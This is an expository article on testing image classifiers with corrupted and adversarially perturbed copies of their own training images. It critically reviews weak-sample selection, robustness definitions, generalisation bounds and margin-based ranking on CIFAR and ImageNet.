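# Testing image classifiers on corrupted copies of their training data

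## Classifiers, corruptions and the data they are tested on

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". The program reads the picture as an array of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which turn this array into a score for every label through a long series of arithmetic operations and return the label with the highest score. The scores depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training means running the network on images with known labels and adjusting the weights slightly, over many passes, until the right label usually gets the highest score.

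A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail on the same photographs after a little noise, blur or fog is added. Researchers usually measure this weakness on images the classifier wasn't trained on. An alternative is to corrupt the training images and count the classifier's errors on them, although this goes against a strong convention in machine learning of not evaluating a model on its own training data.

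### Training, validation and test sets

A large network can get almost every training image right, partly by memorising individual pictures, so its error on those pictures is a poor guide to its error on new ones. Researchers therefore split their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, and the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as how long to train. They leave the test set unused until the end, then use it to estimate the error on new images. The test set has to be separate from the validation set because whichever version did best on the validation images probably did so partly by luck. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

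Four collections of labelled photographs matter here:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, in colour, 32 by 32 pixels each, in 10 classes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same numbers and the same image size, with 100 classes.
- ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 more for testing, in 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, about 120,000 training images and 5,000 test images.

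(Usage is already loose at this point. The 50,000 ImageNet pictures on which everybody tests are officially that dataset's "validation" images.)

In all four, the test images come from the same source as the training images. Clean error on held-out images, meaning the share of unaltered test images that the model gets wrong, thus estimates the error on more pictures of the same kind. It was never meant to estimate anything else. How much it leaves out is easy to see in the results of Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2025), in *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models*, who trained three standard networks on CIFAR-10 and tested each on the clean test images, on copies with common distortions, and on copies with small changes computed to fool the network:

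| Network | Clean error | Mean error, 15 common corruptions | Mean error, 6 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 6.1% | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| DenseNet | 5.8% | 29.1% | 54.7% |
| WideResNet | 5.2% | 27.5% | 56.0% |

Ranking the three networks by clean error gives the same order as ranking them by error on common corruptions, but the reverse of their order under attack. Three networks are too few to establish a general rule, but the increases in error are typical in size. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) report in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* that the loss of accuracy between clean and naturally degraded images is "often as much as 30-40%".

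Clean error gives some indication of how well a network will do on corrupted images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard corruption benchmark, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of distortion at five severities to the ImageNet validation images. Across the networks tested, better clean accuracy mostly went with better accuracy on corrupted images. From AlexNet (2012) to the later ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and error on corrupted images fell too. But the *rise* in error caused by corruptions was, if anything, slightly larger for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet. The ranking of networks also sometimes reverses. DenseNet-121, for example, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but does better on ImageNet-C.

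Researchers differ in how they describe why a clean test set misses the effects of corruption. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) treats corruption as a covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes but the relation between image and label stays the same. Drenkow and colleagues instead treat a snowstorm or a badly focused lens as a draw from the same distribution, but one too rare to have much effect on an average over typical images. Under either description, testers have to produce the altered images deliberately, because an ordinary test set contains almost none.

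### Average case and worst case

"Robustness" is, as Drenkow and colleagues complain, an overloaded term. Some authors use it for plain accuracy on held-out data and others for resistance to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich give two definitions that keep the main meanings apart. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image with true label $y$, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution from which images and labels come. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a set of corruptions, each a function $c$ that turns an image into a distorted image. Corruption robustness is then

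$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim \mathcal{C}}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big].$$

A classifier's score is the share of corrupted images it still labels correctly, averaged over the corruptions. Each corrupted image keeps its original label $y$, because corruption is assumed not to change what the image shows (a truck in fog is still a truck). In principle, the average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but nobody knows those frequencies, and in practice benchmarks weight every type equally.

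Average accuracy across corruptions can hide poor performance on one of them. If a classifier labels 90% of images correctly under each of fourteen corruptions but only 20% under fog, its average is still above 85%, although its errors in fog would be a serious problem in a car. An *error profile*, which lists a model's errors by perturbation type, is useful because it shows such weaknesses.

Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to an image, computed with a particular classifier in view so as to make it err. With a budget $b$ on the size of the change, Hendrycks and Dietterich write

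$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

$\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the change $\delta$ to an image, most commonly measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. A CIFAR image has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours). Under a budget of 8/255, a usual figure for CIFAR, each value may change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference people often cannot see.

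Read literally, the second formula picks one $\delta$ and adds it to every image. Most attacks are nastier than that and compute a fresh $\delta$ for each image, and Nuhu and colleagues likewise score their attacks image by image. The quantity that people usually have in mind is therefore

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p<b\big),$$

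and one minus this is the robust error. The difference is real. Take two images, each of which the classifier gets wrong under some permitted change, but under different changes. By the literal formula the classifier is 50% robust on the pair, and by the image-by-image version it is 0% robust.

Adding fog changes a picture in the same way whichever model processes it, but an adversarial perturbation depends on the model, so two classifiers under the same attack receive different images. A good score on one kind of perturbation does not guarantee a good score on the other, so a test meant to find a model's weaknesses in general has to include both.

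### Four errors

Test images can be clean or perturbed, and can come from the training set or a held-out set, so a classifier has four errors to measure. Most of the argument over testing on training data is about how these four errors relate.

Clean training error is usually close to zero for a modern network. Clean held-out error is somewhat higher (6.1% for the AllConvNet on CIFAR-10), and the difference between the two is the generalisation gap. Perturbed training error is the error on altered copies of the training images. Since the network labels nearly all the originals correctly, nearly all of this error comes from the perturbation. Perturbed held-out error has two possible causes, since the network may mislabel a foggy test image because of the fog or because it would have mislabelled the original too.

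Nuhu and colleagues tested an AllConvNet on images corrupted with frost, and its error was about 45% on training images and below 30% on test images. One would expect the reverse, since the network had already seen the uncorrupted training images, but the two sets were chosen differently. The test images came from CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The training images came from a set that Nuhu and colleagues call CIFAR-10-C1, for which they deliberately chose the 10,000 training images, out of 50,000, on which the network was least stable. This selection raises the error. A fair comparison would need the error on a random 10,000 training images corrupted with frost, which Nuhu and colleagues do not report.

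### Two senses of "held out"

So far, "held out" has described *images* that were absent from training. In robustness research, the term must also cover *types of perturbation* that were absent from training. The two senses are independent, so a network may be tested on a new photograph with a kind of noise used in training, or on a training photograph with a new kind of noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich care a lot about the second sense. They say they aim to measure how classifiers cope with *novel* corruptions, as people do when they see a new photo filter, and they warn that fitting a model to the benchmark's own corruptions would lead researchers to overestimate the model's robustness. They permit ordinary augmentation such as cropping and mirroring, and even training with other distortions such as uniform noise. For tuning, the benchmark includes a validation set of four extra corruption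 types, one for each of its categories: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), allows these four to be used for training as well as validation, provided that the main fifteen stay untouched until the final test.

| | Perturbation type absent from training | Perturbation type used in training |
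|---|---|---|
| Image used in training | Corrupted training images (for example CIFAR-10-C1), for a model trained only on clean data | The altered copies on which a model has retrained |
| Image held out | CIFAR-10-C, for a model trained only on clean data; the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions, when they serve only to choose between models | The four extra corruptions, for a model that trained on them; the Gaussian-noise part of CIFAR-10-C, for a model that trained with Gaussian noise |

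A dataset's place in this table depends on how the model under test was developed, so it can change even if the files stay the same. If a developer finds that a network fails on Gaussian noise and retrains it with Gaussian noise, that part of CIFAR-10-C moves from the left column to the right, because the noise is no longer new to the network, although the pictures still are. A smaller problem is that the CIFAR version of the benchmark, as Wang and colleagues list it, combines the usual 15 corruptions with the four extras, so anyone who tunes on the extras and then averages over all 19 includes tuning data in the final score.

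Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of pictures scraped from the web, and easily found images with the same sorts of noise, blur, weather and compression damage as in ImageNet-C. The largest current models, if trained on such data, have probably already seen most of the benchmark's corruptions, so their high scores could reflect exposure as much as general robustness. Li and colleagues responded with six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics of smaller pictures and checkerboards of light and dark. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, their distorted images are about 70 from the LAION data, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

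Exposure to corrupted images during training does not make a model immune to them, though. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that glass blur still cuts accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4% for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web and tested here without further training on ImageNet's labels. The small networks in the CIFAR experiments were trained from scratch on 50,000 clean pictures, so the corruption types called "unseen" are largely new to them.

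### The procedure of Nuhu and colleagues

Nuhu and colleagues work mainly in the upper left cell. They start with a trained network and its training set, and make 50 *neighbours* of each training image, which are copies with a small random change. They then rank the images of each class by how often, and how confidently, the network mislabels their neighbours. The least stable images are the *weak samples*, and they select as many of these as there are images in the test set, with equal numbers from each class. They apply fifteen common corruptions, each at five severities, and six adversarial attacks to the weak samples, keep the original labels, and compute the network's error for each type. Guided by these errors, they retrain the network on the original training set together with copies altered by one of the attacks and by the worst corruption from each category. They call the perturbed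 weak samples a "validation dataset", although the term ordinarily means images that the model did not train on. Here the network has trained on all the originals, and only the alterations are new to it.

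## Why a robust model should hold up on its own training images

Nuhu and colleagues expect a robust model to "perform well on corrupted versions of the training dataset from which it originated". In their example, ResNet-18, a widely used network, labels photographs of bald eagles correctly but mislabels copies with a little Gaussian noise. The network has learned to recognise the eagles in these photographs, so the noise must cause the errors.

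If a classifier labels a training image correctly but mislabels a corrupted copy that still fits the label, the corruption caused the error. An error on a foggy test image could instead occur because the object is unfamiliar.

Nuhu and colleagues add two practical reasons. This test lets developers train on all their images, whereas ordinary holdout validation sets some aside. Altering the images also yields a large evaluation set where images are scarce. On CIFAR-10, applying fifteen corruptions at five severities, plus six attacks, to 10,000 photographs produces 810,000 images. Those images still show only 10,000 scenes. Similarly, a developer with 300 X-rays could learn a lot about how a classifier handles noise in X-rays, but nothing about how it handles patients unlike those 300.

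### Errors that were there before the corruption

Nuhu and colleagues rank the training images without checking that the network labels each clean image correctly. If the network gets a clean image wrong, it will usually get the neighbours wrong too. The ranking then places that image near the top, so it enters the test, where it is likely to count as a failure under every perturbation type.

Errors the model made before the images were corrupted hardly matter on CIFAR-10. Nuhu and colleagues report errors as multiples of the clean test error. For the AllConvNet on the selected images, the multiple for brightness is 0.465, or an error of 2.8%. Changing the brightness does little harm, so few of the selected images are likely to have been misclassified to begin with. On ImageNet-100, the same calculation for a ResNet-18 gives an error of 31%, and the published results don't show how much of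 that was there before the brightening.

Many of a network's errors on corrupted training images could be on images it also mislabels when clean, because networks trained on ImageNet often mislabel their own training images. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, report the sum of the training error and a second quantity that cannot exceed 1 for 20 pretrained networks. For ResNet-18 the sum is 1.212, so this network mislabels at least 21% of its training images. Even the network with the lowest sum mislabels at least 5%. Testers can easily account for this by dropping the images that the network gets wrong when clean, or by reporting the clean error on the selected images next to the corrupted error.

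### Xu and Mannor's theorem

Nuhu and colleagues cite theoretical work to support their expectation, including *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010). Xu and Mannor study a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ that takes a training set $\mathbf{s}$ of $n$ labelled examples and returns a classifier $\mathcal{A}_{\mathbf{s}}$. The classifier's loss on a labelled example $z$ is $l(\mathcal{A}_{\mathbf{s}}, z)$. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With this loss, the average loss is the error rate.

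The algorithm is $(K, \epsilon(\mathbf{s}))$-robust if one can divide the space of all possible labelled examples into $K$ disjoint cells $C_1, \dots, C_K$, without looking at the training set, so that for every training example $s$ and every possible example $z$

$$\big|\,l(\mathcal{A}_{\mathbf{s}}, z) - l(\mathcal{A}_{\mathbf{s}}, s)\,\big| \le \epsilon(\mathbf{s}) \quad \text{whenever } z \text{ lies in the same cell as } s.$$

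(This $\epsilon$ is a difference in loss, not an attack budget.) In words, an example that falls into the same cell as a training example must have nearly the same loss.

Their simplest example is a two-class classifier with a margin. Suppose that around every training image there is a ball of radius $\gamma$ inside which the classifier's answer never changes. Divide the space of images into regions no wider than $\gamma$, and split each region in two by label. Any new image that shares a cell with a training image lies within the training image's ball and has the same true label, so the classifier is right on both or wrong on both, and $\epsilon = 0$. The number of cells is

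$$K = 2\,\mathcal{N}(\gamma/2, \mathcal{X}, \|\cdot\|_2),$$

where the covering number $\mathcal{N}$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\gamma/2$ that together cover the space of images $\mathcal{X}$.

The definition already contains what Nuhu and colleagues want. If a corrupted copy lands in the same cell as its original, the loss can rise by at most $\epsilon$, simply because that is what "robust" means here. The theorem itself concerns something else, namely the gap between the training loss $l_{\text{emp}}$ and the expected loss $\hat{l}$ on new, *unaltered* examples from the same source. If no loss exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

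$$\big|\hat{l}(\mathcal{A}_{\mathbf{s}}) - l_{\text{emp}}(\mathcal{A}_{\mathbf{s}})\big| \le \epsilon(\mathbf{s}) + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The proof splits the gap into two parts. Within a cell, the model may do worse on new examples than on training examples, but by at most $\epsilon$. The training set may also contain too many examples from some cells and too few from others, just as a die thrown $n$ times rarely shows each face equally often. A standard inequality for such counts limits the total mismatch to the square root in the formula, and each unit of mismatch adds at most $M$ to the gap.

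Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of their property is necessary for an algorithm to generalise as the data grow. Even so, a network with a low clean test error can lack robustness to corruptions such as noise and frost. The AllConvNet errs about five times as often on corrupted test images as on clean ones.

### Counting the cells

For images, $K$ is too large. A bound on an error rate must be below 1 to be useful, but with 50,000 training images, the square-root term alone reaches 1 at about 36,000 cells. Splitting the range of only 15 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image in half already gives 32,768 cells, and splitting all of them gives $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits. Even those cells are coarse, because two images in the same cell can differ by almost half the brightness range at every pixel.

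Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, made the first substantial progress on this term. Most cells contain no training example at all, and their version charges mainly for the occupied ones. With $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of occupied cells and $\zeta$ for the largest loss of the trained classifier, they replace the square-root term by

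$$\zeta\left((\sqrt{2}+1)\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{T}|\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2|\mathcal{T}|\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The total probability of the empty cells is 1 minus the total probability of the occupied cells. A lower limit on the occupied total therefore gives an upper limit on the empty total, so the proof doesn't need to add up the empty cells one by one.

Replacing $K$ with its logarithm gives a far smaller number, but the logarithm of $2^{3072}$ is still about 2,100. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 50,000 images, the formula gives a value above 1 once the images occupy three cells. CIFAR-10 images occupy at least ten, because each of the ten classes needs at least one cell of its own.

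Kawaguchi and colleagues also try coarser divisions. In one, they reduce every image to three numbers by a random projection and use 100 cells, of which the training images of standard datasets occupy fewer than 30. With so few cells, even the 2010 formula gives a small second term, about 0.05 for 60,000 images. But $\epsilon$ can then be large, because two images with roughly the same three numbers may look nothing alike, and a classifier can easily be right on one and wrong on the other.

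Kawaguchi and colleagues leave $\epsilon$ unchanged, and Than and colleagues show how badly this works. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all occupied cells, so it is 1 if in even one cell the classifier gets a training image right and some other possible image wrong. A network with one weak sample can therefore score the same as a network with 50,000. If some pictures could belong to either of two classes, even the best possible classifier fails the measure, because it must get some of those pictures wrong.

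Than and colleagues replace the single maximum by a weighted average over cells. In one version they take the worst difference in loss inside each cell and weight it by the cell's share of the training images. In another they take the *average* difference inside each cell, and in a third simply the average loss there. They computed all of these for the 20 ImageNet networks, with 10,000 cells. For ResNet-50, whose true error is 23.9%, the results were:

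| Bound on the error of ResNet-50 | Value |
|---|---|
| Kawaguchi and colleagues, one global maximum | 1.431 |
| Than and colleagues, worst difference in each cell | 1.430 |
| Than and colleagues, average difference in each cell | 0.743 |
| Than and colleagues, average loss in each cell | 0.546 |

Only the averaged versions fall below 1, and they do so for all 20 networks. But Than and colleagues used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to estimate what happens inside the cells. The bound with the lowest value is therefore largely a reweighted held-out error plus a safety margin, so its close correlation with held-out accuracy (-0.993) is unsurprising. The bound is not much help to someone who wants to learn about new images from training images alone.

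### Shifted images and flat minima

The results so far assume that new images come from the same source as the training images, while fog and noise change the source. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, whom Nuhu and colleagues also cite, extend the cell argument to this case. They bound the expected loss on shifted data by the training loss plus

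$$M\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\frac{n_i(S)}{n}-\frac{n_i(T)}{n}\right| + 2\epsilon(S) + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n_i(S)$ and $n_i(T)$ count the training examples and the shifted examples in cell $i$. If the shift moves every image a little but leaves it in its cell, the sum is zero and the shift costs nothing beyond $\epsilon$. If fog carries all the images into cells where there were none before, the sum reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound is useless.

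Nobody can compute $\epsilon$ without the shifted data, so Zou and colleagues propose a substitute that developers can compute from the training set. This substitute, *sharpness*, measures how steeply the training loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. It equals the squared length of the weight vector times the sum of the loss's second derivatives, one for each weight. Zou and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions and with at least a certain probability, $\epsilon$ has an upper bound that increases with sharpness. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden weights are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. The networks that Nuhu and colleagues test are very different from these.

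Zou and colleagues also found some experimental support for the theory. They trained small four-layer networks on handwritten digits rotated by five angles and tested them on a sixth, using four training methods with six random starts each. Flatter solutions tended to do better at the unseen angle. The trend is clearest for the four middle angles, after an adjustment that puts the sharpness of the different methods on one scale. This is a correlation on an easy dataset, but like the theory, it suggests that a quantity measured on the training set alone can carry some information about performance on shifted images.

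### Small changes and large ones

How much of the test do these results justify? They all turn on closeness in pixel values. An attack with a budget of 8/255 stays close to the original by design, so a network with a large enough margin around its training images must survive it. (A grid of cells fixed in advance is an awkward tool even here, because a small change to all 3,072 values will almost certainly push some of them over a border. The balls around the training images in the margin example avoid the problem.)

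Noise changes an image more than it appears to. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR image about 5.5 from the original in Euclidean distance, while the largest change the 8/255 budget allows is 1.7. Fog and blur can move it further still. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip that is still recognizable after noise, motion blur or a change of saturation, even though each changes some pixel value by 240 of a possible 255 steps.

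A copy with a heavy common corruption lies farther from its original than any margin of useful size reaches, and a division fine enough to be informative will put the two in different cells. The theorems therefore don't support the expectation that a robust model will hold up on such copies. The expectation rests instead on the images' meaning, since people still see the fruit and a good classifier should too. This is a reasonable demand, but only if the label is still true of the corrupted copy.

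### When the label stops being true

Nuhu and colleagues write that the content of the altered images is "approximately preserved". A strong enough change can make the label wrong, either by turning the picture into an example of another class or by removing so much detail that nobody could tell what it shows.

One way to guard against the change of class is to measure how far apart the classes are. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, define $2r$ as the smallest distance between any two images of different classes in a dataset. If no perturbation is larger than $r$, the regions around images of different classes don't overlap, and a classifier can in principle be right on every image and every perturbed copy. For CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the largest change to any pixel value, they find $2r = 0.212$,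 so $r$ is 0.106, or 27/255.

They use $r$ to set the strength of a test. They add random noise of at most this size to test images and report the relative change in accuracy,

$$\text{MSCR} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{noisy}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 76% therefore scores -0.2. The measure is appealing because any loss at this strength is avoidable in principle, so a low score reflects a failure of the classifier.

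The usual attack budget of 8/255 is well within $r$. Nuhu and colleagues make neighbours with random noise and set its size to 0.22, the level at which the networks label only about half the neighbours correctly. If this figure limits the change to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, as their description suggests, it is twice $r$ and slightly more than the distance between the two closest images of different classes. Class separation then no longer guarantees that a neighbour keeps its class, but few neighbours will have changed class, because random noise almost never moves an image towards a particular image of another class.

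The 27/255 figure comes from one pair of images out of 60,000, possibly an odd pair, so it can't be treated as a safe limit for labels in general. Most images are further from any other class. The figure also measures the distance to the nearest image in the dataset, and a picture that people would label differently might be closer. The rose hip keeps its label under heavy blur, even though that change is many times larger than 27/255.

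Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that size alone is the wrong criterion for judging a change. In their rose hip example, a fourth change is exactly as large as the noise, blur and saturation changes, but it turns the picture into a different class. They call changes that keep the true label *safe* and those that alter it *unsafe*. A classifier that predicts "rose hip" after every change of that size is stable, but it is wrong on the unsafe copy. A tester who keeps the old label for the unsafe copy counts a correct prediction as a failure.

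Their alternative looks at the direction of a change as well as its size. For an image $x$, let $u$ be a direction in which the picture eventually turns into another class, and let $g(x,u)$ be the distance one can go in that direction before it does. The threat of a perturbation $\delta$ is

$$\sup_{u}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)},$$

the largest fraction of the way to another class that $\delta$ covers in any such direction. Nobody knows the true class boundaries, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the directions from training images with other labels. A test on training data has those images to hand, and testers could use the measure to discard copies that have moved too far towards another class.

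Severe corruption can leave nothing recognizable in an image. A 32-by-32 image under the thickest fog is close to plain grey, so a viewer may not be able to tell a truck from a frog. A straightforward check is to show people a sample of the copies at each severity and drop the severities at which they can't agree on the label. Without this check, a high error at severity 5 may come from the network or from images that have become unrecognizable.

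### Failure counts for more than success

Suppose a network labels a training image correctly but mislabels a corrupted copy that a person can still recognise. The error is direct evidence of the fragility the test is meant to detect, because the network changed its answer although the correct answer stayed the same. If such errors are common under glass blur and rare under brightness changes, the network is weak against glass blur, at least on these images.

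Success is much weaker evidence. A program could store the whole of CIFAR-10's training set and give any picture the label of the nearest stored image, where distance is again the largest difference in any pixel value. Siedel and colleagues found that training images of different classes are at least 54/255 apart. If every value in a training image changes by less than 27/255, the altered copy is therefore still more than 27/255 from every stored image of another class, so the nearest stored image has the right label. No attack with a budget of 8/255, or even three times that, can make this program err on a training image.

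Yet the program has learned nothing about frogs or trucks. It can only classify a new photograph by finding a stored picture that matches pixel by pixel, which is a poor way to recognise objects. So a model can score perfectly on altered training images and still do badly on new images, clean or corrupted. Trained networks that memorise their data can come too close to this extreme.

Xu and Mannor's theorem holds for any bounded loss, including one that equals 1 whenever the classifier mislabels the *fogged* version of an image. With that loss, the theorem limits the gap between the error on fogged training images and the error on fogged new images. But the limit contains the same 925-digit $K$ and an $\epsilon$ that one bad cell can push to 1. It also concerns the average over all training images, whereas Nuhu and colleagues test a selection of the least stable ones. For now, anyone who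 wants to claim that a network is robust on new images has to test it on corrupted new images.

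## Choosing which training images to corrupt

A developer who tests a network on its own training images can corrupt all of them, a random sample, or only those on which the network is least stable. The first two options give nearly the same error rate. If a network errs on 30% of all its training images in fog, its error on a random 10,000 of them will almost always fall between 29% and 31%. With only 500 random images, the error will usually be within about four percentage points of 30%. Corrupting only the least stable images gives the error on a hard minority, and the result depends on how the developer measures stability.

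### Neighbour accuracy

Nuhu and colleagues took the idea of weak samples from Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, who wanted to find the individual images around which a network is fragile. They made neighbours of each image by rotating it by up to 30 degrees either way and shifting it by up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically. An image's *neighbour accuracy* is

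$$\frac{\text{number of correct labels}}{1 + \text{number of neighbours}},$$

where the 1 stands for the original image, which also counts. If the network labels the original and four of its five neighbours correctly, the neighbour accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Zhong and colleagues call an image weak if this figure is below a cut-off, for which they try 0.75 and 0.50.

They trained three types of network on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). Weak images were common, and almost as common in the training set as in the test set. On CIFAR-10, 40% of training images and 42% of test images had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75. The shares below 0.50 were 16% and 20%, and some of that gap probably comes from the roughly 10% of test images that the networks mislabel even without rotation. These figures involve no selection,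 so they are good evidence that training on an upright picture does little to stabilise a network's answers when the picture is rotated.

Weak images tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. A network's second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, from which the last layer computes the scores. Zhong and colleagues took the median features of each class as its centre. They divided each image's distance from its own class centre by its distance from the nearest other centre, so a ratio near 1 means the image is about as close to another class as to its own. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with the 0.75 cut-off, the average ratio was 0.796 for weak images and 0.558 for the rest. The network also gave more varied wrong labels to the neighbours of weaker images.

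Zhong and colleagues also built two detectors that flag weak images without knowing the true label. One is a small neural network that takes the image's features as input. The other generates 15 neighbours of the image and flags the image if the classifier gives them too many different labels. Zhong and colleagues report each detector's F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of flagged images that are weak and recall $R$ is the share of weak images that the detector flags.

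| Detector | Best F1, cut-off 0.75 | Average F1, cut-off 0.75 | Average F1, cut-off 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads features | 91.4% | 76.9% | 61.1% |
| Compares labels of 15 neighbours | 99.1% | 96.5% | 72.9% |

Both of the best scores come from Fashion-MNIST, where weak images are so common that flagging the same number at random would score 66% and 71%. The neighbour-based detector's high scores are also unsurprising, because it examines the same kind of neighbours that define weakness, and if their labels differ, some must be wrong. It can miss a weak image only if the neighbours mostly share one wrong label. The detectors are for new images, after the network is in use. Someone testing on training images has the true labels and can compute neighbour accuracy directly.

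### The ranking algorithm

Nuhu and colleagues replace the rotations and shifts with random noise, and they weight each error by the network's confidence. (Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each label from its scores, and the confidences for all labels add up to 1.) Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Take an image $x$ with label $y$ and add noise to it: $x_q = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{random}$, with one random number for each pixel value and $\epsilon = 0.22$.
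2. Run the network on this neighbour. If the label is right, the neighbour scores 0. If it is wrong, the neighbour scores the network's confidence in the wrong label.
3. Do this for 50 neighbours, add up the scores and divide by 50.
4. Repeat for every image in the class, and sort the class from the highest average to the lowest.
5. Do the same for each class, and take the same number of images from the top of each list.

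Weighting errors by confidence can change which image ranks as weaker. Suppose images A and B each have five neighbours, and the network mislabels two of A's, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and three of B's, each with confidence 0.4. Image A scores $(0.9+0.6)/5 = 0.30$ and image B scores $(3 \times 0.4)/5 = 0.24$, so A ranks as weaker although the network mislabels fewer of its neighbours. If the network labels both originals correctly, neighbour accuracy is 4/6 for A and 3/6 for B, which ranks B as weaker.

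Weighting images by confidence can be justified because users have more trouble spotting a confident error. But in the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, the weakest images were those whose neighbours received many different labels. A network that switches between labels may well have low confidence in each, in which case the weighting moves these images down the list.

Nuhu and colleagues also describe the score in words, as the average confidence over the *misclassified* neighbours. By that definition, A would score 0.75 and B 0.40, and an image with one very confident error could outrank an image with 50 slightly less confident errors. The algorithm divides by all 50 neighbours, which makes more sense.

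Nuhu and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.22 because the networks then label only about half of the neighbours correctly. With much weaker noise, most images would score zero and the ranking could not separate them. But a 50% error rate may be too high for picking out the weakest fifth. If the network fails on all 50 neighbours for more than a fifth of the images, those images tie on errors, and which of them enter the test depends largely on confidence. They don't report how the scores are distributed.

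They also write the noise only as "random(size(x))", without specifying its distribution. Random numbers between 0 and 1 can only brighten a picture, while numbers centred on zero make it grainy, so the choice of distribution could affect which images are selected.

Fifty neighbours is a reasonable number, but the evidence for it is weaker than Nuhu and colleagues suggest. They say that earlier work by Zhong and colleagues found the average misprediction score to be stable from 50 neighbours on. Zhong and colleagues instead checked the F1 score of their feature-based detector, which changed by less than 3.5 points between 25 and 200 neighbours. If the network errs on half of all possible neighbours of an image, a sample of 50 will usually show an error rate between 36% and 64%. That is precise enough to separate stable images from unstable ones, but not to rank images with similar scores.

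Ranking the CIFAR images takes 2.5 million runs of the network (50 neighbours for each of 50,000 images), and a developer has to repeat it for every new network. Testing the 10,000 chosen images under 15 corruptions at five severities takes another 750,000 runs, for a total of 3.25 million. Testing all 50,000 images under the same corruptions without ranking them takes 3.75 million, so selection saves very little. It saves more with adversarial attacks, many of which need a long series of runs for each image, but a random sample of the same size reduces testing just as much and needs no ranking.

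### Ranking by margin

A much cheaper ranking needs only one run per image. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compare two kinds of margin. The *input margin* $d_{in}(x)$ is the size of the smallest change to the image that makes the network change its label. It shows exactly which images an attack with a given budget can flip, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. The *logit margin* $d_{out}(x)$ is the network's highest score minus its second highest (the scores are also called logits). A network is *margin-consistent* if both margins put all images in the same order:

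$$d_{in}(x_1) \le d_{in}(x_2) \iff d_{out}(x_1) \le d_{out}(x_2).$$

Ngnawé and colleagues prove that this is exactly the condition under which the logit margin can be used in place of the input margin. If the orders agree, for every attack budget some threshold on the logit margin separates the images whose predicted class an attack can change from those whose class it can't. If the orders disagree for two images, then at any budget between their input margins only one of them is vulnerable, but it has the larger logit margin, so no threshold classifies both correctly.

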